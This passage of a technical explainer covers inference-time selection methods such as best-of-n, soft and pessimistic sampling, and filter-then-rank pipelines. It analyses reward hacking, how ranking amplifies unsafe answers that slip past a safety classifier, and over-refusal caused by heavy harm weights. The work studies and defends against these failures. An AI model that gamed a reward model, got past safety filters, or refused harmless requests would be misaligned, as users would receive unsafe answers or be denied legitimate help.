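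Their main theorem says that as $n$ grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It assumes that the true reward is bounded, that the scores have been converted to quantiles, and that stronger selection shifts the output up the ranking in a regular way, as best-of-n does. They then derive four regimes from how the true reward changes at the two ends of the ranking:

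| Regime | True reward among the lowest scores | True reward among the highest scores | Average true reward as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with score | Rises with score | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises with score | Falls with score | Rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls with score | Rises with score | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls with score | Falls with score | Falls |

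The theorem is too broad as stated. Take the true reward $u - u^{10} + u^{100}$, which is bounded and never negative. Its average under best-of-n is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} + \frac{n}{n+100}$$

which rises from 0.42 at $n = 1$ to 0.55 at $n = 4$, falls to 0.45 at $n = 26$ and reaches 0.92 at $n = 1000$. That is two turning points, in a case that the table would class as monotonic improvement. The proof relies on a result about a fixed function of $u$, but applies it to a function that changes with $n$.

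A narrower version does hold for best-of-n. If $r(u)$ is the true reward at quantile $u$, and $r'(u)$ its slope, the average true reward changes with $n$ at the rate

$$\int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^n\,(-\ln u)\,du$$

This is a weighted sum of the slopes, and as $n$ grows the weight moves towards the top of the ranking. If the true reward turns only once along the ranking, the sum can change sign only once, so there is at most one turning point as $n$ grows. An operator doesn't know in advance that the true reward has this shape. A decline between two tested values of $n$ is good evidence of overoptimisation, but an improvement doesn't guarantee that increasing $n$ again will help.

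### Softer ways to select

The number of candidates isn't the only way to control how hard the loop selects. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ candidates and picks one at random, favouring high scores. It picks candidate $i$, with score $r_i$, with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With three candidates at quantiles 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and $\lambda = 5$, the probabilities of being picked are 2%, 18% and 80%.

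Soft selection limits both the harm from a bad reward model and the benefit from a good one. Suppose the operator uses quantiles as scores, sets $\lambda = 5$ and draws an unlimited number of candidates. No kind of answer can then become more than about five times as common as in single draws. In the example where 5% of the top-scored answers are unsafe, the unsafe rate levels off at 1.16%, compared with nearly 5% under ordinary best-of-n. But when only 0.1% of the top-scored answers are unsafe, soft selection lowers the rate only from 1% to 0.96%, while ordinary best-of-n would bring it close to 0.1%.

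Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, $n$ and $\lambda$. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative with one, called Best-of-Poisson:

1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and add 1.
2. Draw that many candidates.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

The winner's quantile then has density $(\mu u + 1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$. At $\mu = 15$ the loop draws 16 candidates on average, and the winner's mean quantile is 0.938, compared with 0.941 for best-of-16. Since $\mu$ doesn't have to be a whole number, an operator can choose a selection strength between best-of-1 and best-of-2, which is useful when the hacking threshold is very low.

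Best-of-Poisson is appealing in theory because it comes close to the best possible trade-off between average score and divergence from the original model. The exact optimum multiplies the probability of every possible answer by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to tune chatbots, has the same target distribution. Sampling from it directly is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text. When scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum at the same average score. But the optimum is defined by the reward model's score, so being close to it gives no protection if unsafe answers score highest.

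### Tuning the strength with labelled answers

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the hacking threshold. It needs a sample of candidates with two numbers each, the ordinary reward model's score and a true-reward label. The labels can come from a stronger language model or from a reward model that is too expensive to run on every request. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Rank the candidates by score and convert each score to a quantile $u$.
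2. For a trial value of $n$, multiply each candidate's true reward by $\left(\frac{1}{n} + \ln u\right) n u^{n-1}$, which measures how a small increase in $n$ changes the chance of returning an answer at that quantile.
3. Add up the results to estimate how fast the average true reward is changing. A positive total means that more candidates would help, and a negative total means they would hurt.
4. Search for the $n$ at which the total is zero, and round it to a whole number.

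In the example with true reward $u^{12}(1-u)$, the total is zero at $n = 12.5$, as it should be. Best-of-Poisson uses the same steps with its own density. Soft best-of-n has no simple density, so HedgeTune simulates many batches of $n$ candidates. It looks for the $\lambda$ at which, within a batch, true reward no longer tends to rise with score among the answers the rule selects. Khalaf and colleagues note that for soft best-of-n, their single-turning-point guarantee doesn't hold and the search can be numerically unstable.

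A zero can also mark a minimum, as in the grokking regime, and some curves have no zero at all. For best-of-n, an operator with the labels can avoid these problems by plotting the whole curve. Sort $M$ labelled candidates from lowest to highest score and let $r_{(i)}$ be the true reward of the $i$-th. The estimated average true reward for each $n$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{M}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{M}\right)^n\right]$$

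If each $r_{(i)}$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, the same sum estimates the residual unsafe rate. Scores for different prompts may not be comparable, so answers should be ranked separately for each prompt.

The number of labelled candidates limits how large an $n$ the curve can cover. With 1,000 labelled candidates and $n = 256$, the top-scored candidate carries 23% of the weight, so mislabelling it could move the estimated unsafe rate by 23 percentage points. Running the loop at the intended $n$ and labelling the answers it selects is more efficient.

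Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods in two experiments. In the first, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model from 2023, wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers then corrupted the reward model so that it ranked the best summaries in reverse order, and measured the chance that the returned summary was at least 10% better than a random one. On this measure, tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% with roughly 50 or more candidates, even when the corruption affected only the top 5% of summaries.

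The second experiment used reward models with naturally occurring errors. The researchers treated a larger reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller ones, with 44 million parameters, on its preferences. Some of the small models were trained on clean preferences and others on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. The researchers applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Overoptimisation was worse with wrong labels and with less training data. Where true reward peaked, tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost flat as $n$ grew. For some reward models, true reward fell from the second candidate onward, so it was best to take a single answer without selection. For others, it fell or stayed flat before rising at large $n$.

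These results show that the right strength varies widely between reward models, even those trained with the same recipe. They don't show how far tuning would reduce unsafe outputs. The true reward in the second experiment was a learned model of general preference, and the generator and reward models were far smaller than those in current products.

### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

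Even with a well-chosen $n$, another selection rule might make better use of the same candidates and scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that one can. They measure a reward model by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the generator's ordinary answers, and a selection rule by its regret, the average true reward it loses compared with a better model. Best-of-n has two sources of regret:

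- With too few candidates, the loop may not draw a good answer. This part shrinks roughly as $1/n$.
- With too many, it finds answers that the reward model overrates. This part can grow as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

The square root comes from errors on rare answers. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the reward model is exactly right on 99% of answers but overrates the other 1% by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared error is still $0.01^2$. A single draw has only a 1% chance of being overrated, but a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated answer, and best-of-n may well pick it.

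Balancing the two parts leaves a worst-case regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible rule achieves order $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, these are losses of about 0.046 and 0.01. The gap arises because increasing $n$ is the only way to find rarer good answers, but it also makes the selection more aggressive.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. The operator draws as many candidates as the budget allows and controls the strength of selection with a second setting, $\beta$:

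1. Draw $N$ candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the average of $\max(0, (r_i - t)/\beta)$ over the candidates is 1.
3. Give each candidate the weight $\max(0, (r_i - t)/\beta)$. Candidates that score below the threshold get zero, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.
4. Go through a batch of candidates and accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or an ordinary draw if none is.

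With scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, so the method picks the top candidate 62.5% of the time. Since the weights have a ceiling, a rare overrated answer can't dominate the output however many candidates the operator draws. For a fixed $\beta$, the regret stays bounded as $N$ grows.

In experiments, pessimism's advantage was clearest with a weak reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-8,192 with the smallest reward model was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, while pessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With the two strongest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12% to 13%. Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ but kept $n$ fixed at 8,192.

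Huang and colleagues think the differences were small because the maths answers were either right or wrong. In their theory, best-of-n is close to optimal when the true reward has only two values and $n$ is well chosen. A verdict of safe or unsafe also has two values, so an operator who cares only about the unsafe rate has less reason to switch to pessimism than the main result suggests.

Adam Block, a co-author of that paper, later defended best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block argue that open-ended answers may have no meaningful true score to average. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, and often evaluate the results the same way. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a selection rule by its win rate, the chance that its answer beats an ordinary draw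 from the generator, with a tie counting as half. They measure a reward model by how often it disagrees with the true ranking on random pairs. By these measures, no rule can beat best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ by more than a logarithmic factor, and InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse.

Best-of-n can still overoptimise when $n$ is too large, so the paper also proposes a variant that draws $N$ candidates and returns a random one from the top $\lceil N/M \rceil$. With $N = 256$ and $M = 16$, that means one of the 16 highest-scoring candidates. If $M$ stays fixed, drawing more candidates makes the cut-off more precise but doesn't make the selection more extreme, and no kind of answer becomes more than about $M$ times as common as in ordinary draws. In the example where 5% of the top 1% is unsafe, the variant returns an unsafe answer 1.6% of the time, about the same as best-of-16, while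 best-of-256 does so 4.7% of the time. Its answers outscore 97% of ordinary draws on average, compared with 94% for best-of-16, but it needs 16 times as many candidates. The paper proves these guarantees but doesn't test the variant on language models.

Win rate is a poor measure of safety because it doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is. Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe, and the reward model ranks these above all others but orders the rest perfectly. It judges 98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-16 with this reward model raises the win rate from the 50% of an ordinary draw to about 80%, but it also raises the unsafe rate from 1% to 15%.

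Mean squared error can be just as misleading. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a reward model that scores every answer as perfectly safe has a mean squared error of only 0.01. This corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the guarantees of Huang and colleagues allow a loss of around 10 percentage points, ten times the original unsafe rate. Neither measure shows how the reward model handles the rare unsafe answers, so an operator needs to measure the unsafe rate directly.

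Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution differs from prompt to prompt. Their method looks at how the candidates' scores are distributed near the maximum:

1. Draw $N$ candidates and scale their scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take roughly the top $\sqrt{N}$ scores and use the Hill estimator, a standard statistical tool for studying extremes, to measure how densely answers crowd towards the maximum.
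3. If high scores are rare, select aggressively, as soft best-of-n does. If many answers score close to the maximum, use weights that rise only in a straight line with the score.
4. Pick one candidate at random with those weights.

The reasoning is that when high scores are rare, a rule that only weakly favors them would miss the few good answers. When many answers score close to the maximum, small differences in score are more likely to be errors, so strongly favoring the highest score gains little and risks more.

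Hsu and colleagues tested this on maths and multiple-choice questions with generators of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and on general instructions with Pythia-1.4B. As the number of candidates rose to 1,024, the true reward from best-of-n often began to fall, and the pessimistic method stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails usually reached a higher true reward than the pessimistic method and avoided the decline. The comparison may understate how well the pessimistic method can perform, because the paper's formula for it leaves out the threshold. That formula would give the top candidate in the earlier four-score example a 41% chance at any setting, compared with 62.5% in the original algorithm at $\beta = 0.2$.

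Hsu and colleagues warn that the method's estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, that it can be wrong when scores form several clusters, and that the operator has to tune the method's settings on validation data. A more basic problem for safety is that the method uses only scores, which don't show whether an answer is safe. The two reward models in the first table can produce exactly the same distribution of scores on the same prompt, although one leads to an unsafe rate of 4.7% at $n = 256$ and the other to 0.17%. The operator therefore has to label high-scoring answers and, if too many are unsafe, change the ranking, either by filtering candidates first or by adding a separate penalty for unsafe answers.

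## Filtering first and ranking second: how a filter's errors are amplified

If a reward model ranks some unsafe answers near the top, an operator can try to remove them before the ranking starts. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study this design, which they call constrained best-of-n:

1. Draw $n$ candidates independently.
2. Score each one with a safety model, and discard those below a threshold.
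3. Return the remaining candidate with the highest score from the reward model.
4. If no candidate remains, abstain.

*LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google dialogue model that dropped candidate responses below a safety threshold, then ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were.

The filter removes many unsafe candidates but lets some through, and the reward model then ranks these alongside the safe ones. Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the learned safety check but violates the true criterion. Abstaining doesn't count as safety hacking. They separate two causes, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the presence of unsafe answers among the candidates that pass the filter. Amplification is the extra chance of returning one of these answers because the reward model favours them.

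### How ranking can undo a filter

The contamination on a given prompt is the unsafe share of the survivors:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{chance that a draw is unsafe and passes the filter}}{\text{chance that a draw passes the filter}}$$

A loop that returned a random survivor would have an unsafe rate of $\kappa$ however many candidates it drew, just like a redraw loop.

Current filters let through a fair number of unsafe answers. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 filters on the output of reasoning models. On final answers, the filter with the best balance of errors missed 10.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. If 2% of a generator's answers are unsafe, a filter with these error rates reduces the unsafe share to 0.25% of the answers that pass. On an attack prompt where half of the answers are unsafe, 11% of those that pass are still unsafe.

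Filters that do well on prompts may do much worse on answers, which are what this pipeline filters. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number out of 100, for filters of the same size on both tasks. On a benchmark with many adversarial prompts, the score was 95.9 for prompts and 71.9 for answers, largely because the harmful answers were hard to catch.

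Ranking can cancel the filter's whole improvement. If the reward model scores every unsafe survivor above every safe one, the loop returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one gets past the filter. For the generator with 2% unsafe answers, this happens 2.1% of the time with 10 candidates, which is slightly worse than returning a single unfiltered answer. With 256 candidates, it happens 42% of the time.

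### When unsafe survivors win

Real reward models don't always rank unsafe survivors first. To work out how often an unsafe one wins, Wachi and colleagues compare how often safe and unsafe survivors reach high scores. Let $A(t)$ be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. Let $B(t)$ be the same chance for an unsafe draw. For any $t$, the probability of safety hacking is at least

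$$(1-A(t))^n - (1-A(t)-B(t))^n$$

This is the chance that no safe survivor scores above $t$ and at least one unsafe survivor does, in which case the unsafe one must win. The probability is also at most

$$1-(1-B(t))^n+(1-A(t)-B(t))^n$$

because an unsafe survivor can't win if a safe one scores above $t$ and no unsafe one does.

Suppose that one draw in 1,000 is an unsafe survivor above some high score and one in 10,000 is a safe survivor above it. With 1,000 candidates, the lower bound puts the chance of an unsafe output at 57% or more. Now suppose that with another reward model, 8% of draws are safe survivors above some score and 0.01% are unsafe survivors above it. With 64 candidates, the upper bound puts the chance of an unsafe output at 1.1% or less. An operator who labels high-scoring survivors can therefore use these formulas to show that a loop is safe or unsafe on a prompt.

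The limiting case is the paper's most striking result. Suppose that as $n$ grows, the operator can keep raising the score $t_n$ so that

$$n\,A(t_n)\to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad n\,B(t_n)\to\infty$$

In words, the expected number of safe survivors above the score falls to zero, while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. Wachi and colleagues describe this as the unsafe survivors having the heavier upper tail. The probability of safety hacking then approaches 100%. Even if the condition holds on only 1% of prompts, the overall unsafe rate can't settle below 1%.

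The condition is strict, because it requires almost all of the highest-scoring outputs that pass the filter to be unsafe. If the unsafe share levels off at 30% towards the top of the ranking, the loop's unsafe rate approaches 30% instead.

A low average error doesn't rule the condition out. In Wachi and colleagues' worst case, a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, a safe one it gives 99.9% of the time and an unsafe one it gives 0.1% of the time. The unsafe answer just passes the filter and scores slightly higher than the safe one, so the loop returns it whenever it is among the candidates. The chance of that is $1-0.999^n$, which is 1.6% with 16 candidates, 23% with 256 and 95% with about 3,000. Yet both learned models have a tiny average error, because they are wrong about only one draw in 1,000. With a filter that lets through a tenth as many unsafe answers, the chance still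 reaches 95%, but at about 30,000 candidates.

A simulation in the same paper gives the reward model random errors. Each draw has a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of being rejected. Safe answers that pass have a true quality of 0.8, and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's error is normally distributed, with a spread of 0.2 on safe answers and 1.0 on unsafe ones. An unsafe answer that passes therefore usually scores well below a safe one, but occasionally scores far above it.

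The share of unsafe answers rose from 2.3% at $n = 1$ to 99.96% at $n = 8192$, and average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Few operators would draw thousands of candidates per request, but the same assumptions give about 29% unsafe answers at $n = 256$.

Drawing many candidates wasn't enough to cause the failure. When Wachi and colleagues gave safe and unsafe answers the same error spread of 0.2, safety hacking disappeared by $n = 32$. With a spread of 0.6 on unsafe answers, it reached 69.7% at $n = 8192$. Under the theory, this rate also approaches 100% as $n$ grows, so even where the limit applies, it may be a poor guide to the rate at a realistic $n$.

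These results cover only loops that draw candidates independently, filter them once and rank them once. In tree search, critique-and-revise loops and agent loops, earlier scores can influence what the model writes next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such loops could amplify a filter's errors more, but do not prove or test this.

### The test on a language model

For their main experiment, Wachi and colleagues took harmful requests from three public collections, using 179 for calibration and 714 for testing. They drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The filter was Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, and an answer passed if its safe score was at least 0.95. Labels from a separate classifier, from the HarmBench project, stood in for the true criterion. To estimate the rate at each $n$, the researchers averaged over 100 random orderings of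 the candidates.

They used two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, to rank the candidates that passed the filter. The candidates, filter decisions and labels were the same for both, so any difference in the results comes from the ranking.

The researchers also split the failures into two kinds. In the first, only unsafe candidates survive the filter, so every selection rule returns an unsafe answer. In the second, both safe and unsafe candidates survive, and an unsafe one scores highest.

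| | $n = 1$ | $n = 256$, Beaver | $n = 256$, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe survivor | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe survivor outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All unsafe answers | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. At $n = 1$ there is no competition between candidates, so every failure is of the "no safe survivor" kind. Drawing 256 candidates removed most of these failures, since nearly every prompt had at least one safe survivor, but it also gave the reward model unsafe survivors to choose from. The new failures outnumbered the prevented ones with Beaver but not with Skywork.

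Replacing Llama Guard with ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, produced a similar but weaker pattern. With Beaver as the reward model, the unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8% (standard errors 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points). Wachi and colleagues treat this result only as supporting evidence. At $n = 256$, 1.0% of the returned answers were unsafe because no safe candidate had passed the filter, and 13.8% because an unsafe candidate had passed and outranked the safe ones.

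Where both safe and unsafe candidates survived the filter, an unsafe one ranked first 35% of the time, which implies that both kinds survived on about 39% of the prompts where the loop gave an answer. With the same candidates and the same filter, a perfect ranking would have produced an unsafe rate of 1%, and the worst possible ranking about 40%. An operator who knows only the filter's accuracy can't tell where in this range a system's unsafe rate will fall.

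These percentages exclude requests on which the loop abstained. With ShieldGemma, abstentions fell from 14.2% at $n = 1$ to 1.3% at $n = 256$, so users got more answers, and a higher proportion of those answers were unsafe. As a share of all requests, unsafe answers rose from roughly 10% to roughly 15%.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because every prompt was a harmful request. A filter has far fewer chances to pass an unsafe answer when nearly all of the generator's answers are safe. There appears to be no published test of this kind with a generator from 2025 or 2026. The safety labels are also uncertain. If the HarmBench classifier wrongly marks some detailed but harmless answers as unsafe, and Beaver ranks detailed answers higher, the ranking would select those answers more often and exaggerate the rise. A second evaluator, GPT-5 mini, gave each answer a score that penalised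 both unsafe and useless answers. With Beaver, this score fell as $n$ grew, which makes it less likely that the rise comes from HarmBench's errors alone.

### Why the two reward models disagreed

Beaver's training is a likely explanation, although Wachi and colleagues don't test it. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and trained Beaver on the helpfulness rankings alone. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies ranks higher for helpfulness, but the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. A reward model trained on such helpfulness rankings will tend to score full compliance highest when a request is harmful.

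Dai and colleagues designed Beaver to be used with a second model, which they trained on the harmlessness rankings to estimate an answer's cost. They used both models to train a chatbot for high reward at a limited average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same idea to best-of-n by combining reward and cost into a single score. Constrained best-of-n uses a filter in place of the cost model. The filter has no effect on how the answers that pass are ranked, so an answer that barely passes is ranked on the same basis as one that is obviously safe.

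Skywork learned from a broader mix of preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) trained it on 26 million pairs of answers chosen with the help of human annotators and language models. The version that Wachi and colleagues used scores 96.7 out of 100 for safety on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. This may explain why, among the answers that passed the filter, the ones Skywork scored highest were more often safe.

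But a good benchmark score is weak evidence about how a reward model will rank answers to harmful requests. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared how several reward models rank different ways of responding to such requests. QRM-Gemma and a model from the Tulu family ranked full compliance highest whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the 27-billion-parameter QRM-Gemma scored 95.8 for safety, less than a point below Skywork. If both papers used the same version, its high safety score did not reflect its preference for compliance.

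Another option is to build safety into the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training reward that gives zero to a severe violation, however helpful the answer is. An operator could use such a score to rank the answers that pass the filter, but this would help only if the score caught violations that the filter had missed. If the filter and the reward use the same safety model, an unsafe answer that passes the filter will probably also get a good safety score.

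### Putting a ceiling on amplification

An operator who doesn't trust the reward model can limit its influence. Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which applies Huang and colleagues' pessimistic selection rule to the survivors. The rule clips the reward scores to a fixed range of width $R$, which prevents extreme scores, and then picks a survivor at random with weights that favour high scores. The weights average 1, so the rule is three times as likely to return a survivor with a weight of 3 as an unweighted random pick would be. A larger $\beta$ makes the weights more equal.

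The guarantee comes from a general theorem about any rule that selects from the survivors. Let $C$ be the average squared weight, which is 1 for a random pick and grows as the rule concentrates on fewer answers. The chance of returning an unsafe answer then differs from $\kappa$ by at most

$$\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

Under constrained pessimistic sampling, $C$ is at most $1+R/\beta$ for any $n$, so drawing more candidates can't push the unsafe rate above a fixed limit.

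The limit is looser than it needs to be. With the simulation's values of $\kappa$ = 2.5%, $R$ = 4 and $\beta$ = 1, the theorem allows an unsafe rate of up to 34%. But Wachi and colleagues also show in their proof that no single weight can exceed $1+R/\beta$, or 5 here. No kind of answer can then be more than five times as common as under a random pick, so the unsafe rate is at most 12.5%. This simpler bound, $(1+R/\beta)\,\kappa$, is at least as tight as the published one whenever either is below 100%.

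The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every $n$ up to 8,192. With $\beta = 0.02$, which allows weights up to 201, the rate reached 15.2% at $n = 8{,}192$.

Simpler rules can also limit amplification. One is to apply Sriraman and Block's method to the candidates that pass the filter, picking at random among the top-scored ones. Another is to accept candidates that meet a fixed quality threshold, which works because the threshold doesn't rise as the loop draws more candidates. *SafeSpec* (2026) takes this approach with segments of an answer, checking each against a safety threshold and then checking those that pass against a quality threshold.

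The drawback of a ceiling on the unsafe rate appeared when Wachi and colleagues ranked answers with Skywork. At $n = 256$, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain constrained best-of-n. Among the answers that passed the filter, Skywork tended to rank safe ones highest, so always taking the top answer was safer. Pessimistic sampling spread its choices over more of the filtered answers, and its unsafe rate stayed closer to the 9.1% of a single filtered answer. The theorem limits how far the rate can move from $\kappa$ in either direction, which is the same trade-off as in soft best-of-n.

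An operator can find out which case applies by labelling top-scored survivors and random survivors from the same candidate pools. If the top-scored survivors are unsafe less often, a ceiling will probably make the system less safe on that kind of traffic. It may still be worth having for prompts that the sample didn't include, where the reward model might favour unsafe answers. If the top-scored survivors are unsafe more often, the operator needs a different reward model or a ceiling. If random survivors are already unsafe too often, a ceiling won't be enough, and the operator needs a better filter or a safer generator.

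## Setting the balance between helpfulness and harm

An operator can score each candidate for helpfulness and estimated harm and use both scores to pick the winner, rather than only filtering candidates before ranking them. Soft best-of-n and HedgeTune control how strongly a loop selects for a given score. With two scores, the operator also has to decide how much weight to give harm, which affects how often the system refuses harmless requests.

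### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a loop has drawn three candidates for one request:

| Candidate | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, a full answer with a risky detail | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| B, a slightly less complete answer without it | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| C, a refusal | 0.5 | 0 |

A weighted sum scores each candidate as $r - wc$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ the harm score and $w$ the weight on harm. A's reward is 0.6 higher than B's and its harm score is 0.9 higher, so the loop selects A when $w$ is below 0.67. B's reward is 1.9 higher than the refusal's and its harm score is 0.3 higher, so the loop selects B when $w$ is between 0.67 and 6.3. Above 6.3, it selects the refusal.

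Constrained best-of-n rejects candidates whose cost is above a hard threshold and ranks the rest. The ranking can favour candidates that the threshold wrongly accepted. In this example, any threshold from 0.3 to just under 1.2 selects B, and a lower threshold selects the refusal.

The operator can also limit the average cost over all requests. If every request produces these three candidates and the limit is 0.6, the loop can return A for a third of requests and B for the rest. The average reward is then 2.6, compared with 2.4 for always returning B, but a third of responses include the risky detail.

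Choosing the refusal is right only if B is harmful. If B is harmless and the cost model wrongly gave it a cost of 0.3, any weight above 6.3 causes over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request.

Drawing more candidates can make over-refusal worse. Suppose a generator refuses a harmless request 5% of the time, and the weight on avoiding harm is so high that a refusal outscores every real answer. Best-of-16 then refuses whenever any of the 16 candidates is a refusal, which happens 56% of the time.

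### Fitting the weight to an average cost

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a method, LARA for short, that chooses the weight from a limit on average cost:

1. Draw several answers to each prompt in a calibration set, and score their reward and cost.
2. For a trial weight $w$, give each answer to a prompt a share proportional to $e^{(r-wc)/\beta}$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the scores may move the output away from the original model.
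3. Use these shares to compute the average cost for each prompt, then average over the prompts.
4. Raise $w$ if the result is above the limit and lower it if it is below, until the two match.
5. Run best-of-n with $r - wc$ as the score.

The search in step 4 is quick because the average cost never rises as $w$ rises. The researchers used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 answers each. They repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamples of this data and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting weights, so that sampling error would be more likely to make the system too cautious than too lax. The resampling took about two minutes.

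The expected-cost guarantee is exact for a loop that picks answers at random according to the shares in step 2. The researchers describe it as exact for best-of-n, but best-of-n always returns the top-scored answer, so its average cost can differ. They advise drawing at least as many candidates per request as there were answers per calibration prompt. They also prove a bound on the error in the fitted weight, but that bound does not cover the safety of any single answer. An operator therefore has to measure the average cost of the finished loop on new prompts.

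A loop that meets the limit can still return severely harmful answers. If 99 answers have a cost of −4.2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −4.06, which satisfies a limit of −4. The guarantee also covers only the learned cost, and only on prompts like those in the calibration set. As Wachi and colleagues point out, LARA optimises against this learned cost. The winning candidate is therefore likely to be one whose harm the cost model underestimates, so the winner's curse applies to harm as well as to reward.

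The researchers tried a range of limits with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and best-of-20. Lower costs mean less estimated harm:

| Limit on average cost | Fitted weight | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no weight meets the limit | |

The loop met every achievable limit. But tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 reduced the measured cost by only 0.14 and raised the weight tenfold. In the three-candidate example, the same change in weight would replace answer B with a refusal. The example and the table use different scales, so the table doesn't show that Llama refused more often. But a sudden jump in the weight means the limit is close to the lowest cost the generator can reach, and the operator should read some of the selected answers before accepting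 the setting.

The limit is hard to interpret. The researchers trained the cost model on comparisons between pairs of answers. The standard loss for this depends only on the difference between the two costs, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. Because Llama's average cost was already low, they set its limit at −4, compared with 0.8 for another small model, Qwen-2.5-3B. Neither number corresponds to a known rate of unsafe outputs.

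For the main comparison, the researchers scored Llama's answers to 1,024 test prompts with separate reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. With no weight on harm, best-of-20 returned highly harmful answers. The fitted weight of 0.6 gave the best balance of any method that left the model unchanged. A weight of 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only marginally less harmful. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, achieved a better balance than any of these methods.

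GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave similar ratings at all three weights. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini may have been rating overall quality both times. But its ratings would also stay flat if the weight changed the cost model's scores without changing the actual harm much. Telling these explanations apart would require human labels.

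### Tracking a budget while the model writes

LARA scores finished answers. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, propose InferenceGuard, which keeps a running account of each answer's cost during generation:

1. Give each answer a cost budget, which was 10 in the experiments.
2. Write 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
3. Subtract each continuation's cost from its remaining budget, and heavily penalise any that has used it up.
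4. If every continuation is over budget, draw again, blocking the tokens that the failed attempts used at the same positions.
5. Keep the best quarter by reward and extend them in the same way until the answers are complete. Return the best one.

One version adds a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the generator's internal states as input. It predicts whether the finished answer will stay within the safety limit and how high its reward will be. The loop can then drop a draft that the critic predicts will exceed the limit, before the harmful text appears.

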